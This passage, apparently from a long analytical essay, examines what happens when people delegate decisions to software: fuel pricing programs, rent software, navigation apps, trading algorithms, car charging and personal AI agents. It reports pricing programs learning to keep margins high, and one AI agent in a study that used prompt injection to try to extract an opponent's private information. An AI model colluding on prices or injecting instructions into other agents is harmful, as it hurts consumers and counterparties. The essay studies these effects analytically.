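| German petrol | Petrol stations | The station's profit | Drivers buying fuel | Margins before and after stations appeared to adopt it |
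| American flats | Landlords | Higher rental income | Tenants | Lawsuits, without a ruling on how much rents rose |
| Navigation apps | Drivers | The fastest route for one driver | Other drivers and residents of side streets | Traffic models and local reports |
| Share-index futures, 2010 | An investment fund group | Selling at a fixed share of trading volume | Other investors | Regulators' reconstruction of the trades |
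| Car charging | Electric car owners | Charging at the cheap rate | Everyone on the local network | Charger records and a field experiment |

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Competing stations' software can read the same prices. By 2017, stations could easily buy AI pricing programs that learn from past sales, and the developers say most customers let them run without human intervention.

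Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, measured what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it from how each station's prices behaved. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It looks for abrupt changes in four measures:

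- how many times a day the station changes its price
- how quickly it reacts to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices respond to the price of crude oil
- how strongly they respond to local weather.

The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in summer 2017.

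Stations that adopt the software may differ in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new software for all its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station.

The estimates changed somewhat between versions. In a working paper with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three measures instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters.

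| Type of market | Change in margin, 2021 version | Change in margin, later version |
|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | 0.8 cents a litre, about 9% | About 15% |
| Only station in its area | No significant change | No increase |
| Small market, only some stations adopt | No change | No increase |
| Small market, all stations adopt | 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% | Almost 40% |

The 2021 version defines a small market as one with two stations, and the later version as one with two or three. The average effect depends a good deal on how the researchers identify adopters, but the estimate for small markets where every station adopts hardly changed. That pattern is hard to explain if the software only predicts demand better, because a station with no competitors should benefit from better predictions too. The highest prices charged by stations without competitors fell after adoption.

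In two-station markets where both stations had adopted pricing programs, margins began to rise only after about a year. Each station also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the data show the higher margins for only about six months. The researchers also couldn't see whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program, and they report no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company.

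### How prices can rise without an instruction to collude

Fast reactions can make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose a fuel station sells 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100. It lowers its margin to 8 cents and starts taking 600 litres a day in sales from its competitor. If the competitor takes a day to notice, the station earns €128 that day. If the competitor's program matches the cut within an hour, the customers go back and the station earns only about €82. A program that tries out prices and keeps the profitable ones would learn not to cut the price, even if its owner had asked only for profit.

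Prices can also rise without any such learning. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) show that firms can sustain higher prices when some of them can change prices faster than others or are committed to a pricing program. As a made-up example, take two shops with similar products and no running costs. Each sells

12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other shop's price).

| How shop 2 sets its price | Prices of shops 1 and 2 | Profits of shops 1 and 2 |
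|---|---|---|
| At the same time as shop 1 | 4 and 4 | 32 and 32 |
| Just after shop 1, at whatever price earns it most | 4.29 and 4.07 | 32.1 and 33.2 |
| With a program that always matches shop 1 | 6 and 6 | 36 and 36 |

In the second row, shop 1 charges more because it knows that shop 2 will match part of the increase. In the third, the matching program removes any reason for shop 1 to undercut, and both shops charge what a monopoly owning both would charge. Shop 2 could then make 40.5 by cutting its price to 4.50. If shop 2's owner set prices by hand, shop 1 would expect this cut and wouldn't charge 6. A program that the owner leaves alone therefore works as a commitment, as in the models of strategic delegation.

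Some online merchants use a related tactic, setting their repricing tools to periodically reset a price to a higher level in the hope that competitors will follow. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that when a merchant adopted such a strategy against fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. A model in which merchants choose strategies for their software fits the data better than the standard model of price cycles. The tactic was rare even in a sample chosen to include products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

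This is difficult for competition law, which in most countries forbids agreements between firms but allows each firm to buy pricing software independently. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test a program against simulated competitors and flag it if it keeps prices high by punishing price cuts. Such a test would catch the matching program in the table but might miss the shop in the second row, which only responds sensibly to the price it sees.

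### Rent software and the law in late 2026

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Unlike the petrol programs, the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords and lets landlords decline its recommendations, which Newsday describes as daily suggestions.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the states suing RealPage allege that landlords gave the company information about their available flats, rents and discounts, which its software used to suggest rents that would make landlords more money. The states also allege that RealPage took steps to get landlords to accept the suggestions automatically. If that's right, the landlords were in practice delegating their prices to a common adviser, though they could still refuse its suggestions.

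An adviser shared by competing sellers could raise prices in ways that separate programs can't. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, presents a model in which sellers' prices become more correlated when a pricing program can see changes in demand at competing sellers. The correlation increases more when one developer designs the programs for all the sellers than when each seller has its own design.

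Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlement amount doesn't measure how much the software raised rents. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, says that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court hasn't decided who is right.

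RealPage also settled with the federal government without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, and a North Carolina judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease.

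Other cases continue. A court refused to dismiss the suit by Illinois and eight other states around the end of September 2026. LivCor, one of the landlords the states had sued, has agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' confidential data to set rents. In the District of Columbia's separate suit, a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

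States have also passed new laws. California's, in force since January 2026, covers "common" pricing algorithms. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is common if at least two parties use it and it uses competitors' data. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another firm to adopt the price the algorithm recommends.

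New York went further and forbade landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". On September 29, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban. The judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to some extent, and called the decision a "close call" (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The reasoning may not extend to full delegation, because a program that sets the rent itself isn't obviously giving anyone advice.

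The federal settlement and the California law deal with shared software and shared data. Neither would clearly apply to two neighbouring petrol stations that each run their own program and read each other's public prices.

### How a faster route can slow everyone down

A navigation app usually looks for the quickest route for each driver. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that drivers who each choose the quickest route can all end up slower when a new road opens. An app can have the same effect by telling drivers about a side street that only locals used to know.

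Suppose 600 people drive to work. They can cross a narrow bridge and then take a long main road, or take another long main road and then cross a second narrow bridge. Each main road takes 35 minutes, however busy it is. A bridge takes one minute for every 20 cars that use it. If half the drivers choose each route, each bridge takes 15 minutes and everyone gets to work in 50 minutes.

The side street connects the two bridges in 3 minutes, which lets a driver avoid both main roads. The trip takes 15 + 3 + 15 = 33 minutes when nobody else is on the side street, so the app recommends it. But a driver who takes it crosses both bridges and slows down the people on each. In the table, all app users are assumed to take the side street, while the other drivers still divide evenly.

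| Drivers who follow the app | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 200 | 43 minutes | 55 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 400 | 53 minutes | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 600 | 63 minutes | – | 63 minutes |

The app gives each driver accurate advice throughout. Even when all 600 follow it, a driver who went back to an old route would need 65 minutes. A researcher who compared users with non-users would find that the app saves users 12 minutes when 200 people have it and 7 minutes when 400 do, even though the average journey gets longer as more people use it.

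Real apps also steer people around accidents and help those who would have chosen bad routes, so their overall effect could be good or bad. Arora and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* that the app reduced travel times and emissions in Salt Lake City. But most of the researchers worked at Google, and they had to simulate traffic without the app.

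The clearest complaints about navigation apps have come from particular neighbourhoods. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near a busy bridge to New York, closed about 60 streets to outsiders during rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. This is evidence that traffic shifted onto local streets, but not that the region's drivers lost time overall.

An app company that advises many of the drivers in a city could also route them better overall than they would route themselves. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (2016), Çolak, Lima and González modelled the morning rush in five cities and found that drivers would save substantial time collectively if a central system gave even moderate weight to the delay each driver causes others. In the example above, only about 40 of the 600 drivers should use the side street. Those 40 would have a much quicker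 journey than the rest, so the company would have to decide who gets it, and might lose customers who learned that it had sent them the slow way.

### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

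Markets were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, an investment fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. These programs avoid holding large positions, so they soon resold the contracts, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% target means selling about 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the target rises to 1,800, although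 no new long-term buyer has arrived.

In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, a safeguard on the exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

The fall also spread to individual shares. Many firms' automated systems stopped trading when prices moved unusually far, which left few serious buyers for some shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those just before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

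The fund's program did what its principal had asked, and the traders' programs kept their risks low. But the fund's own selling caused part of the volume that its program was instructed to follow. That instruction may have seemed cautious because it makes a seller trade slowly in a quiet market. The sale took about 20 minutes, while a sale of similar size that the fund group had carried out earlier that year, using some manual trading, took more than five hours.

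The sequence of trades is more certain than how much the program contributed to the crash. Many others were selling that afternoon, and prosecutors later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that a market can become unstable even while its most active programs trade as usual.

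### Cheap electricity and a new peak at midnight

Electricity companies often charge less at night, to move demand away from the busy early evening. A car owner can take advantage of this by setting the car to begin charging when the cheap period starts, but if all the neighbours do the same, their cars will all begin charging at once.

*A First Look at the Impact of Electric Vehicle Charging on the Electric Grid in The EV Project* (Schey, Scoffield and Smart, 2012) compared home charging in the Nashville and San Francisco regions. In Nashville, where participants paid the same rate all day, charging rose gradually as people came home, peaking after 8 pm. In San Francisco, where most could choose a cheaper night rate, charging jumped at midnight, when that rate began, and peaked at 1 am.

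The midnight jump does little harm if the power stations have spare capacity at that hour, but it may still overload the equipment that serves a single street. Suppose ten houses share a transformer, and each has a car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If all ten cars start at midnight, they draw 70 kilowatts. Spreading the same charging evenly over eight hours would reduce that to 17.5 kilowatts.

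*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on electric car charging. A cheaper off-peak rate moved charging out of the busy hours, but many cars then charged at the same time, creating new and larger peaks that exceeded the limits of local equipment more often. When a central system decided when each car would charge, the new peaks disappeared, and the owners tolerated the arrangement well.

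Smart thermostats can similarly synchronise heating across homes. Lee and Zhang (2022) found in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* that night-time energy-saving settings make many homes start warming up at the same time in the morning. As more homes heat with electricity, this could raise the daily peak in electricity demand.

British rules partly address this problem by requiring home chargers, by default, to wait a random period of up to ten minutes before starting or stopping in response to a scheduled time or price signal. This protects the grid from a sudden jump in demand, but in the ten-house example, all the cars would still be charging together by ten past twelve. To lower that peak, the delays would have to spread over several hours, or the chargers would have to adjust to one another's charging.

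### What these data can't separate

A person or firm that adopts such software usually lets a program decide and also gets information it didn't have before. A simple comparison of adopters with everyone else therefore mixes the effects of delegation and new information with any prior differences between the two groups.

The petrol study accounts for the choice to adopt better than most observational studies do, but a brand that pays for pricing software might also change its supply contracts or other pricing policies at about the same time, which would affect margins at all its stations. The results by market type suggest that weaker competition was the cause, but they don't show that delegation was necessary to weaken it. A manager who saw every competitor's price on a screen and changed prices by hand might also learn not to undercut, though probably more slowly.

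In the RealPage case, landlords got both their competitors' data and a recommended rent. The federal settlement limits the data but still allows the recommendations, so comparing rents before and after it could give some evidence of how much the data mattered. But landlords know about the lawsuits and may be more cautious for that reason alone.

Drivers face a milder form of the same difficulty, since an app tells them about the side street whether or not they follow its advice. In the charging experiment, by contrast, the researchers controlled which owners got the cheap rate and which got central management, so the owners' own preferences are less likely to explain the difference.

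None of the studies of prices and traffic described here measured the effect of delegation itself. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same information and let only one of them automate the decision.

### Personal agents reach millions of people

Unlike these systems, which each do one job, personal agents can do many, and they have spread quickly. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21, 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, in September for customers on more expensive plans, and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Dots can browse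 the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

We can't tell from the number of accounts how often people let an agent decide something, or how many of those decisions affect a group. But even occasional use could matter when many agents try to get the same thing. If one in 10,000 of Muse's users asked for a table at the same restaurant on the same evening, 1,000 agents would compete for it. Agents from the same company might also make correlated errors, or all choose the same alternative when the first choice is full, much as the drivers all turn to the side street.

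Meta and OpenAI are well placed to find out. They could randomly give some users an agent that acts and others one that finds the same options but leaves the decision to them. They would have to assign agents by whole town, because people without acting agents would still be affected by their neighbours' agents.

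## Whose interests a delegate should serve, and who answers for the result

An agent looking for a restaurant table could book three and cancel two once its user decides where to eat. This suits the user but keeps two tables from other diners, and in many places no rule forbids it. Some people think an agent should do everything for its principal that the rules allow, while others think it should also give some weight to the people its actions affect.

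### The case for loyalty and the case for restraint

The argument for loyalty starts from how people use lawyers. A lawyer argues one side of a dispute because the other side has a lawyer too, and a judge decides between them. A client who suspected the lawyer of balancing both sides' interests would hold back awkward facts. Likewise, a tenant might not mention a planned holiday to a delegate that might then offer the tenant's share of the battery to the neighbours. The delegate also has far more information about its principal than about the family next door, so it could easily misjudge who needs the power more.

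An artificial agent's moral judgement may also be unsteady. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), which describes a project by Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, cites a test of four leading AI models. The models changed their moral judgement in 0% to 22% of cases when the same considerations were presented in a different order.

The argument for restraint is that rules never cover everything, and agents may find the gaps faster than anyone can close them. Levine and Muthukrishna point out that agents can each serve their users faithfully and still produce an outcome none of the users wanted. Levine has studied how people judge an action by asking "What if everybody did that?" If every agent booked three tables for the same evening and later cancelled two, restaurants would turn diners away and then sit two-thirds empty.

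The two sides also disagree about what loyalty means. As Dawes pointed out, people often care about more than their own money, so an agent that took every advantage on their behalf could be acting against their wishes. The agent could ask first, but someone who has to answer a question about every neighbour gains little by delegating.

Agents that consider a group's interests can also hurt people outside the group. If petrol stations' agents took one another's profits into account, they would keep prices high and drivers would pay more. Levine and Muthukrishna list such collusion among the risks they plan to study. One standard they consider is contractualism, which judges right and wrong by what the people affected could agree to, and drivers would be unlikely to agree to such collusion.

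### When only some agents hold back

Someone whose agent makes concessions may lose out to people whose agents don't, and may then switch to a more selfish agent. The ten-person public goods game from the first section shows how large the loss can be. Each player has 20 tokens, and every contributed token returns 0.3 to each player. Suppose some agents contribute 5 tokens to help the group and the rest contribute nothing.

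| Agents that contribute 5 tokens | Each contributor's principal ends with | Each other principal ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| One | 16.5 | 21.5 |
| Nine | 28.5 | 33.5 |
| All ten | 30 | – |

If only one agent is considerate, its principal ends up with 3.5 fewer tokens. But if a rule makes every agent contribute 5 tokens, each principal ends up with 30 instead of 20. Even a principal who wants complete loyalty therefore has a reason to vote for the rule, and an agent can then follow it without disadvantaging its principal.

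The rule needs enforcement, because whoever breaks it gains 3.5 tokens whatever the others do. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 35 tokens, which is more than the rule-breaker would have at the end of the round. Such a rule also works only for conduct that somebody can specify and check. A building's managers can cap the power each delegate draws, but they would find it much harder to enforce a general duty to be considerate.

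People may also oppose such rules. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed people about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. Participants approved of others buying such cars but disapproved of laws requiring them, and preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. A cap on evening heating is a much smaller sacrifice, so people might accept it more readily.

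### How developers approach the question

Developers haven't settled how far an agent should go for its user. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still seeking a reasonable outcome. The company has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and rules. It is also weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents. A second account of the report, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the company, which declined to comment.

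Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its January 2026 statement of how the model should behave, takes a middle position, under which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but not represent that side's interests. This guides how an agent should treat a neighbour's agent, but not how much power it should leave in the battery.

Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading trial, gives some evidence of how much users lose when their agents also consider other people. According to Colliander, half of the 201 employees' agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to also try to get everyone a book they liked. Some of the considerate agents deliberately took books that their own users had ranked lower. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Anthropic's cheapest model to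 a stronger one gained about six times as much. Considerate agents therefore gave up little in this market. But people who like different books can all do well from swapping, which isn't true of tenants who want the same power.

In its report on the same trial, Anthropic compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. It suggests that agents may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Both would mainly protect the client, so they would do little for someone whose neighbour has a very capable and loyal agent.

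Whether a delegate should do everything the rules allow also depends on how good the rules are. In the more than 180,000 negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues ran between AI agents, one agent used prompt injection (planting instructions in text that another model will read) to try to get private information from its opponent. If no rule forbids this, complete loyalty might seem to require it.

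### What people consider appropriate

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested what people consider appropriate when a language model acts for someone. In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people from a representative British sample rated how appropriate each of the 11 ways to divide £10 in whole pounds was in a dictator game. Half read that a person was dividing the money, and the other half read that the person had delegated the decision to a language model.

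In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. The players were either two people, a model making offers to a person, or a person making offers to a model. In both experiments, participants used a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question was the most common one, so the ratings reflect what they thought others would say.

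The table shows how much the average rating changed when a model replaced a person.

| Amount for the other player, out of 10 | Making this division, when a model decides | Refusing this offer, when a model made it | Refusing this offer, when a model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
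| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

The changes are statistically significant for divisions that give the other player 0 to 7, and for refusing a model's offer of 6 or more. None of the changes in the last column are significant. A drop of 0.2 would result if three in ten people lowered their answer by one step on the scale.

Participants rated an equal split highest regardless of who divided the money. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be ungenerous when its decision is final. But when a model divided the money, the rating for an equal split fell almost as much as the rating for giving £4. An equal split isn't ungenerous, which suggests a broader objection. Some participants may have disapproved of letting a model decide at all.

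The researchers also conclude that a model shouldn't be too generous with its principal's money, because participants found it more acceptable to refuse generous offers from a model. This finding doesn't clearly support the case for loyalty, since refusing such an offer makes the principal lose the remaining money too. In the British experiment, giving away £8 or more didn't draw significantly more disapproval when a model did it. Borthakur and colleagues, who studied how people play rather than what they consider appropriate, found that people were less likely to refuse a high offer when it came from an AI. We therefore can't tell from these results how generous people want someone's agent to be.

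The last column is easier to interpret. Participants didn't seem to mind a model turning down an offer on someone's behalf, even though this also left the other player with nothing. Neither game involves a resource that several people share, and Niszczota and Antoniou suggest testing a public goods game next.

### Which decisions people are willing to hand over

Surveys provide little evidence about which decisions people would actually delegate. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation as acting on an AI's answer in a consequential decision with little checking or thought. It finds that most studies instead measure people's intentions, willingness or self-reported use of AI. These studies suggest that growing numbers of people consult AI about health, law, money and personal problems, and that younger people are more willing to take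 guidance from it. They give little indication of whether people who consult AI would also let an agent act for them, for example by booking medical treatment.

People can also use AI often without trusting it much. Among Niszczota and Antoniou's British participants, 55% used it at least a few days a week, but only 9% chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of trust. Among the Americans, the figures were 66% and 13%.

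*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites several experiments in which people were reluctant to let an algorithm make decisions that affected someone else. In the 2022 collective-risk experiment, most people who had delegated said they would rather play the game themselves next time. This reluctance might limit delegation in groups, but only if people realise that a decision affects others. A driver choosing a route or a tenant setting a thermostat may not think about anyone else.

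### Does a delegate take the blame?

People sometimes delegate to other people to avoid responsibility for being selfish. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had some participants divide money with a passive recipient themselves, while others chose an agent to do it. The agents competed to be chosen, and participants tended to pick those who gave recipients little. Recipients ended up with less than when participants divided the money themselves, although no one who used an agent had to take the money directly or ask anyone else to. Participants who used agents also felt less responsible.

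Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people who lose out from a delegated decision blame the delegate rather than the person who delegated it. One of four players could either give everyone 5 points, or take 9 and give 9 to a second player but only 1 each to the other two. The first player could also leave this choice to the second. When the second player chose the unequal split, the two who lost out mostly punished the second player and largely spared the first, although the first had gained just as much.

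A machine has no money to lose, so either the principal takes the blame or no one does. Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten picture puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm that made mistakes about as often as the people in the room. The affected participant could add or take away up to 40 units, worth €4, and chose an amount for each possible case before learning which one applied.

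| Delegate available | Result for the other participant | Average reward for using own answers | Average reward for delegating | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Good | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.72 |
| Person | Bad | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.56 |
| Machine | Good | 23.78 | 27.00 | 0.11 |
| Machine | Bad | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.04 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person, but their evidence is weak. After a bad result, delegating to a machine improved the reward by 4.43 units, compared with 0.97 for delegating to a person, but the researchers didn't test whether the two effects differ. The *p*-value for the difference, calculated from the *p*-values they report, is about 0.20. Delegating to a machine also raised the reward by 3.22 units after a good result, so participants may simply have liked the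 use of a machine.

The principals didn't try to exploit any such leniency. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who expected to have made more mistakes were more likely to delegate. But the principals gained nothing directly from a bad result, and people might be less forgiving of a tenant whose delegate took too much power and left that tenant warmer than everyone else.

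### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody seems to deserve the blame for what a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that we can hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. If the machine learns, its user and its maker may both fail to meet that condition. In a group, the problem can arise even if every machine works as intended. Suppose ten delegates receive the same cold forecast, and all of them charge their tenants' private batteries early, which empties the shared one. Each tenant asked only for a warm flat, and the manufacturer tested the delegate in one flat at a time, where it worked well.

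One reply is that people are responsible for the risks they take, even if they can't predict exactly what will happen. A dog's owner, for instance, is responsible for a bite even without having foreseen it. The reply seems right for the manufacturer in the example, who could have foreseen that identical delegates might act together and could have tested ten at once. It works less well for a tenant, whose own delegate made only a small difference and who couldn't see what the others were doing.

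The law can also assign liability without deciding who deserves blame. It could make the manufacturer pay for the damage because the manufacturer is best placed to prevent it. The signed document that Anthropic has considered could clarify what a user accepts responsibility for, but it could also leave the user answering for things they can't control. Feier and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term for such people, "moral crumple zones", after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash.

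A third approach is to hold the whole group of agents responsible. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List discusses the idea that a company or a state can be an agent with its own goals. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, recommends treating a coordinated system of agents as one accountable entity, as the law treats a corporation. This could work for a team of agents with an owner and insurance, but it is harder to apply to agents that happen to use the same road, because they have no shared funds to pay damages and no management to change their behavior.

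People may still be angry after they are compensated. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for harm but a machine isn't a suitable target. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the death. Feier and colleagues see this as possible evidence of the gap. Another philosopher, Steven Kraaijeveld, replies that wanting retribution doesn't justify it, and that we should learn to control that desire instead of finding someone to punish.

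### Who may set the terms

Even if someone pays for the damage, people may disagree about who had the right to decide how the agents should deal with one another. On this question, Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, draws on Thomas Hobbes, who called a representative an "actor" and the person represented the "author" of the actor's authorised actions. If a tenant authorises a delegate to trade electricity, its trades bind the tenant. But thousands of such trades also produce going prices and standard terms, which nobody authorised.

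These terms may not be visible in any single agent. Baronchelli and colleagues rewarded language-model agents for choosing the same name their partner chose. The agents settled on shared names, and a population could develop a strong preference for one name even though no agent showed it individually. A company that inspected its agents one at a time would miss such a preference.

Human markets also produce prices that nobody authorised, and few people think those prices illegitimate for that reason. But people who object to how a market works can turn to courts, regulators and elected politicians. Baronchelli asks whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents could likewise turn to an authority able to put things right. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and nobody will be able to settle disputes between them, and would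 prefer to divide power among different institutions, as markets do. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Virgilio Almeida and coauthors for several centres of authority.

Tomašev and colleagues want people to design markets for agents before these markets form by accident. They call them "sandbox economies" and pay particular attention to permeability, which is how much the market and the wider economy can affect each other. A less permeable market could contain a crash, but no single company or government controls how permeable it is. A firm that keeps its agents inside a protected market loses business to firms that don't, so creating the protection is a social dilemma.

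Tomašev and colleagues suggest sharing a scarce resource by giving each user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid. Suppose every tenant gets 100 credits a week to bid for power. One spends 70 on a cold Monday evening, while another saves theirs to charge a car on Friday. The result passes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test if no tenant would rather have another's power and leftover credits than their own. Rich tenants can no longer use their money to outbid poor ones, but a better agent might get the same power on Monday for 50 credits, leaving its tenant with 20 more to spend. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that people without agents would need other protection.

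They also propose directing agent markets towards public goals, such as cutting pollution, as long as people choose the goals by consensus and through democratic processes. Such a process gives the rules a source of authority within one town or country, but it doesn't settle whose vote counts when the agents and the people they affect are in several countries.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. It sorts systems by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest kind, one organisation is in charge of every agent. A building's owners could give their strata body that role for the shared battery. The body could set limits by vote, hear complaints and bar a delegate that breaks the rules.

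When navigation apps filled Leonia's streets with traffic, residents could turn to their town, which had the power to close the roads to outsiders. Drivers who pay more because of petrol stations' pricing programs have less recourse, because the stations may have made no agreement that a competition authority could act against.

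## How far the game results carry over to real decisions

A finding has external validity to the extent that it holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. For the delegation experiments, this raises two separate questions: whether people who are generous in a game are also generous elsewhere, and whether delegating changes behaviour elsewhere as it does in the game.

A game can correctly predict the effect of delegation even if it doesn't predict how each person behaves outside it. Suppose Ana and Ben contribute a lot in a game, while Carla and Dev contribute little. At home, Ana and Carla leave plenty of charge in a shared battery, while Ben and Dev leave almost none. Knowing what someone did in the game then doesn't help predict what they do at home. But if delegating makes all four contribute 5 units more in the game and leave 5 units more at home, the game correctly predicts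 the effect of delegation. A game could also show exactly who is generous at home but be misleading about delegation, if delegating raised contributions in the game and lowered them at home.

A single choice is a poor guide to someone's usual behaviour, which weakens any correlation between two such choices. If only half the variation in each choice reflects lasting differences between people, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as 0.3. An experiment on delegation compares averages over many people, so much of this noise cancels out. A weak correlation is still a reason for caution, because if generosity depends heavily on the details of a situation, the effect of delegation may too.

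### The dispute over laboratory games

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that games can exaggerate how much people care about others. In their model, a person choosing an action *a* gets a total benefit of

*M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

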